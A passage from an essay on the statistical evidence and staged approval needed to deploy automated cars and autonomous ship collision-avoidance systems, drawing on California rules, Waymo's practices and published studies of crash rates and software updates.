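*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to the study, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles might then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. This is a sensible way to get an answer sooner, but it assumes that automated cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper but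 sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian would look safer than it is, and seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

California's mileage requirements are far below any of these figures. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) describes rules that require a company to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. A car with no crashes in 50,000 miles could still have a crash rate about 30 times the human rate for reported crashes. Heavy lorries must complete 500,000 miles in each phase, but even with no crashes over that distance, their rate could still be about three times the human rate. Testing can reveal a bad system within these distances, but they are too short to show that a system is safe. Most of the proof therefore has to come from the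 safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the company must also submit.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far such other evidence could shorten the road test. If a developer is justifiably 90 per cent confident before any road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to give 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the developer starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the car needs 476 million miles. The calculation assumes the hardest case to detect, in which a car that is not 100 times safer is only slightly worse than a human driver. Since stronger initial confidence saves so many miles, someone other than the developer should check whether the evidence supports it.

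### Why updates and new routes weaken the count

These counts are valid only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. If the 20 ships get new software every three months, each version has only about 9,000 encounters, and the upper bound after three months without a failure is about 1 in 3,000. The owner can count encounters from earlier versions only if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

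Zhao and colleagues quantify that belief. In their example, after a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needs, the developer updates the software or moves the car to another city.

- If the developer is certain that the change made the car no less safe, it needs no more miles.
- If the developer is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles.
- If the developer is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million more, far more than the original test.

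In the 80 per cent case, miles driven before the change do not reduce the 20 per cent chance that it made the car worse. This looks odd because the car has a good record and probably still deserves it. A long trend of improvement doesn't rule out a worse car either, because the latest update may be the exception, and nobody will know until failures appear.

Running each new version through the same recorded encounters and simulated emergencies as the old one can help developers judge whether the old version's record still applies. Waymo uses data from earlier releases where they are still relevant to how the new release behaves, and how far it relies on them depends on how much has changed. On a ship, nearly all of the old record might still apply after an improvement to the compass display, but a retrained program for recognising boats should probably start a new one. A ferry company should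 probably also start a new record when it moves its advisory system from a quiet fjord to a harbour full of sailing boats.

### When to move up, hold or step back

Published practice gives much more guidance on how to decide whether a system is ready than on what numbers to require. Developers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) found it hard to define when an automated car is safe enough, and no company reported a generally effective solution. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which assesses ships against technical standards. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), he finds no common benchmark for autonomous navigation at sea either.

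Human performance is the usual baseline on the road. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for automated vehicles use it, but only the EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system will drive. Otherwise, a system that drives only on motorways could look good against an average that includes country roads at night. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly requires that switching the system on reduce the average risk of injury and death. A ship's system should likewise have to perform better than officers on the same route in the same weather.

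Waymo reviews each release against 12 criteria, including predicted crash rates, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules, cybersecurity, and how often the car stops where it shouldn't. Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria but don't give the pass marks. Waymo sets these before the review, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. No single criterion decides the outcome, but one event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

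At Waymo, the experts responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. All of them work for the company, while a regulator adds an outside check. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a process in which the manufacturer submits its safety case and a type-approval authority decides whether the car may go on the road. California's regulator also reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

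Approval can be gradual. Waymo introduces a release gradually and limits the total miles that its fleet may drive and the share driven in each city. A shipowner could similarly limit the number of encounters that a system handles without an officer on watch. If the upper bound on dangerous choices is 1 in 12,000 encounters and the owner allows 1,200, the expected number of dangerous choices is at most about 0.1. The owner can then review the results before allowing more.

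Stepping back can also be partial. The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* suggests temporarily switching a system off on particular stretches of road. The following table illustrates how these practices might be adapted to a ship's collision adviser. No regulator has adopted it.

| Evidence | Move up | Hold | Step back |
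|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own choices, reviewed blind | Upper bound is below a limit set before the trial | Too few encounters to tell | Error rate is clearly above the limit, or one grave error has no known cause |
| Fog, dense traffic and sensor faults | Passes separate tests for each, including simulation | Good results only in easy conditions | Errors cluster in one condition: withdraw the system there |
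| Recognising its own limits | Slows, stops or calls for help in time without a prompt | Sometimes needs an officer to notice | Carries on after losing a sensor or its position |
| Software and route | Same as in the trial, or shown to be no worse | A major change starts a new count | Results worsen after an update: restore the old version |
| Officers, if they will supervise | Catch enough errors while watching, after months of good performance | Nobody has measured this | Catch fewer errors than the safety case assumes |

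A system that stays at the advisory stage has not necessarily failed. If it prevents collisions, it may be worth its price even if it never becomes good enough to steer alone. Kei favours gradual steps with testing at each one, but adds that a higher level of autonomy is not always better and that the right level depends on the operation.

### Pressure to cut the crew first

A shipowner saves on wages only when fewer officers work on the bridge, and the evidence to justify that change may take years to collect. A good safety record from officers and the advisory system working together is available sooner, and the owner may be tempted to use it to argue that the ships need fewer officers, even though those officers helped to produce the record. Uber made a similar cut when it removed the second person from its test cars, months before the fatal crash in Tempe.

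The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a plan that is more careful in some respects. In June 2026 the shipowner Polaris, the software company Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and ABS began studying a bridge that could be left empty in light traffic on the open ocean, partly to reduce working hours. The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes. Polaris will decide when someone must be on the bridge based on the ship's own operating data and how quickly the crew can respond.

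Starting in open water is sensible, but the ship's data will contain few encounters to learn from. If the ship meets one other vessel a day for 200 days and the system never makes a dangerous choice, the system could still fail in up to 1.5 per cent of encounters. The plan also depends on the system recognising that the sea is no longer quiet and calling somebody early enough. ABS intends to analyse hazards and the system's safety functions, which doesn't require thousands of encounters. But ABS is a partner in the study as well as the evaluator of the system's safety, so an independent review would be valuable. Avikus expects the first autonomous product on the market under IMO's code to be a system that allows the bridge to be left empty, and it may arrive before the experience-building phase has produced much evidence.

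Cutting the crew also makes it harder to return to the advisory stage, because an owner can switch off a faulty system by radio but can't add officers to a ship in the middle of the Pacific. The owner should therefore keep enough officers to stand normal watches when the system first acts alone, even if this delays the saving on crew.

Publicly promised dates create a similar pressure. Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis would have no safety monitors by the end of 2025. Engadget reports, based on a crowdsourced tracker, that the monitors appeared to be gone from the whole Austin fleet only in August 2026. The delay may have been prudent, but Tesla had announced a date rather than conditions for removing the monitors, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in the meantime.

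### When to skip the supervised stage

A company can go from advice to full automation without asking ordinary operators to supervise in between. This is the better choice when those operators would catch few of the machine's errors in time, as Google concluded about its customers, and when the machine can handle its own failures. If Zhao and colleagues are right about takeovers, the log from a supervised stage would also become less informative as the software improved. The company would still need safety drivers during testing, which California requires before any driverless trial.

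Kalra and Paddock point out that waiting can also do harm. When a test wrongly fails a car that is safer than human drivers, people go on dying in crashes that the car would have avoided. They recommend pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, because testing before release cannot remove all uncertainty.

Whether a ship can skip the advisory stage depends largely on what it can do when its system fails. A small ferry in a sheltered harbour may be able to stop and hold its position until someone ashore responds. Its owner could therefore keep a captain in charge while testing the system in shadow mode, then move directly to full automation on that one route. A loaded tanker in a busy strait can't safely do the same, because it needs a long distance to stop and may then drift into other traffic. Its owner should keep the system advisory unless the system can handle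 its own failures there.
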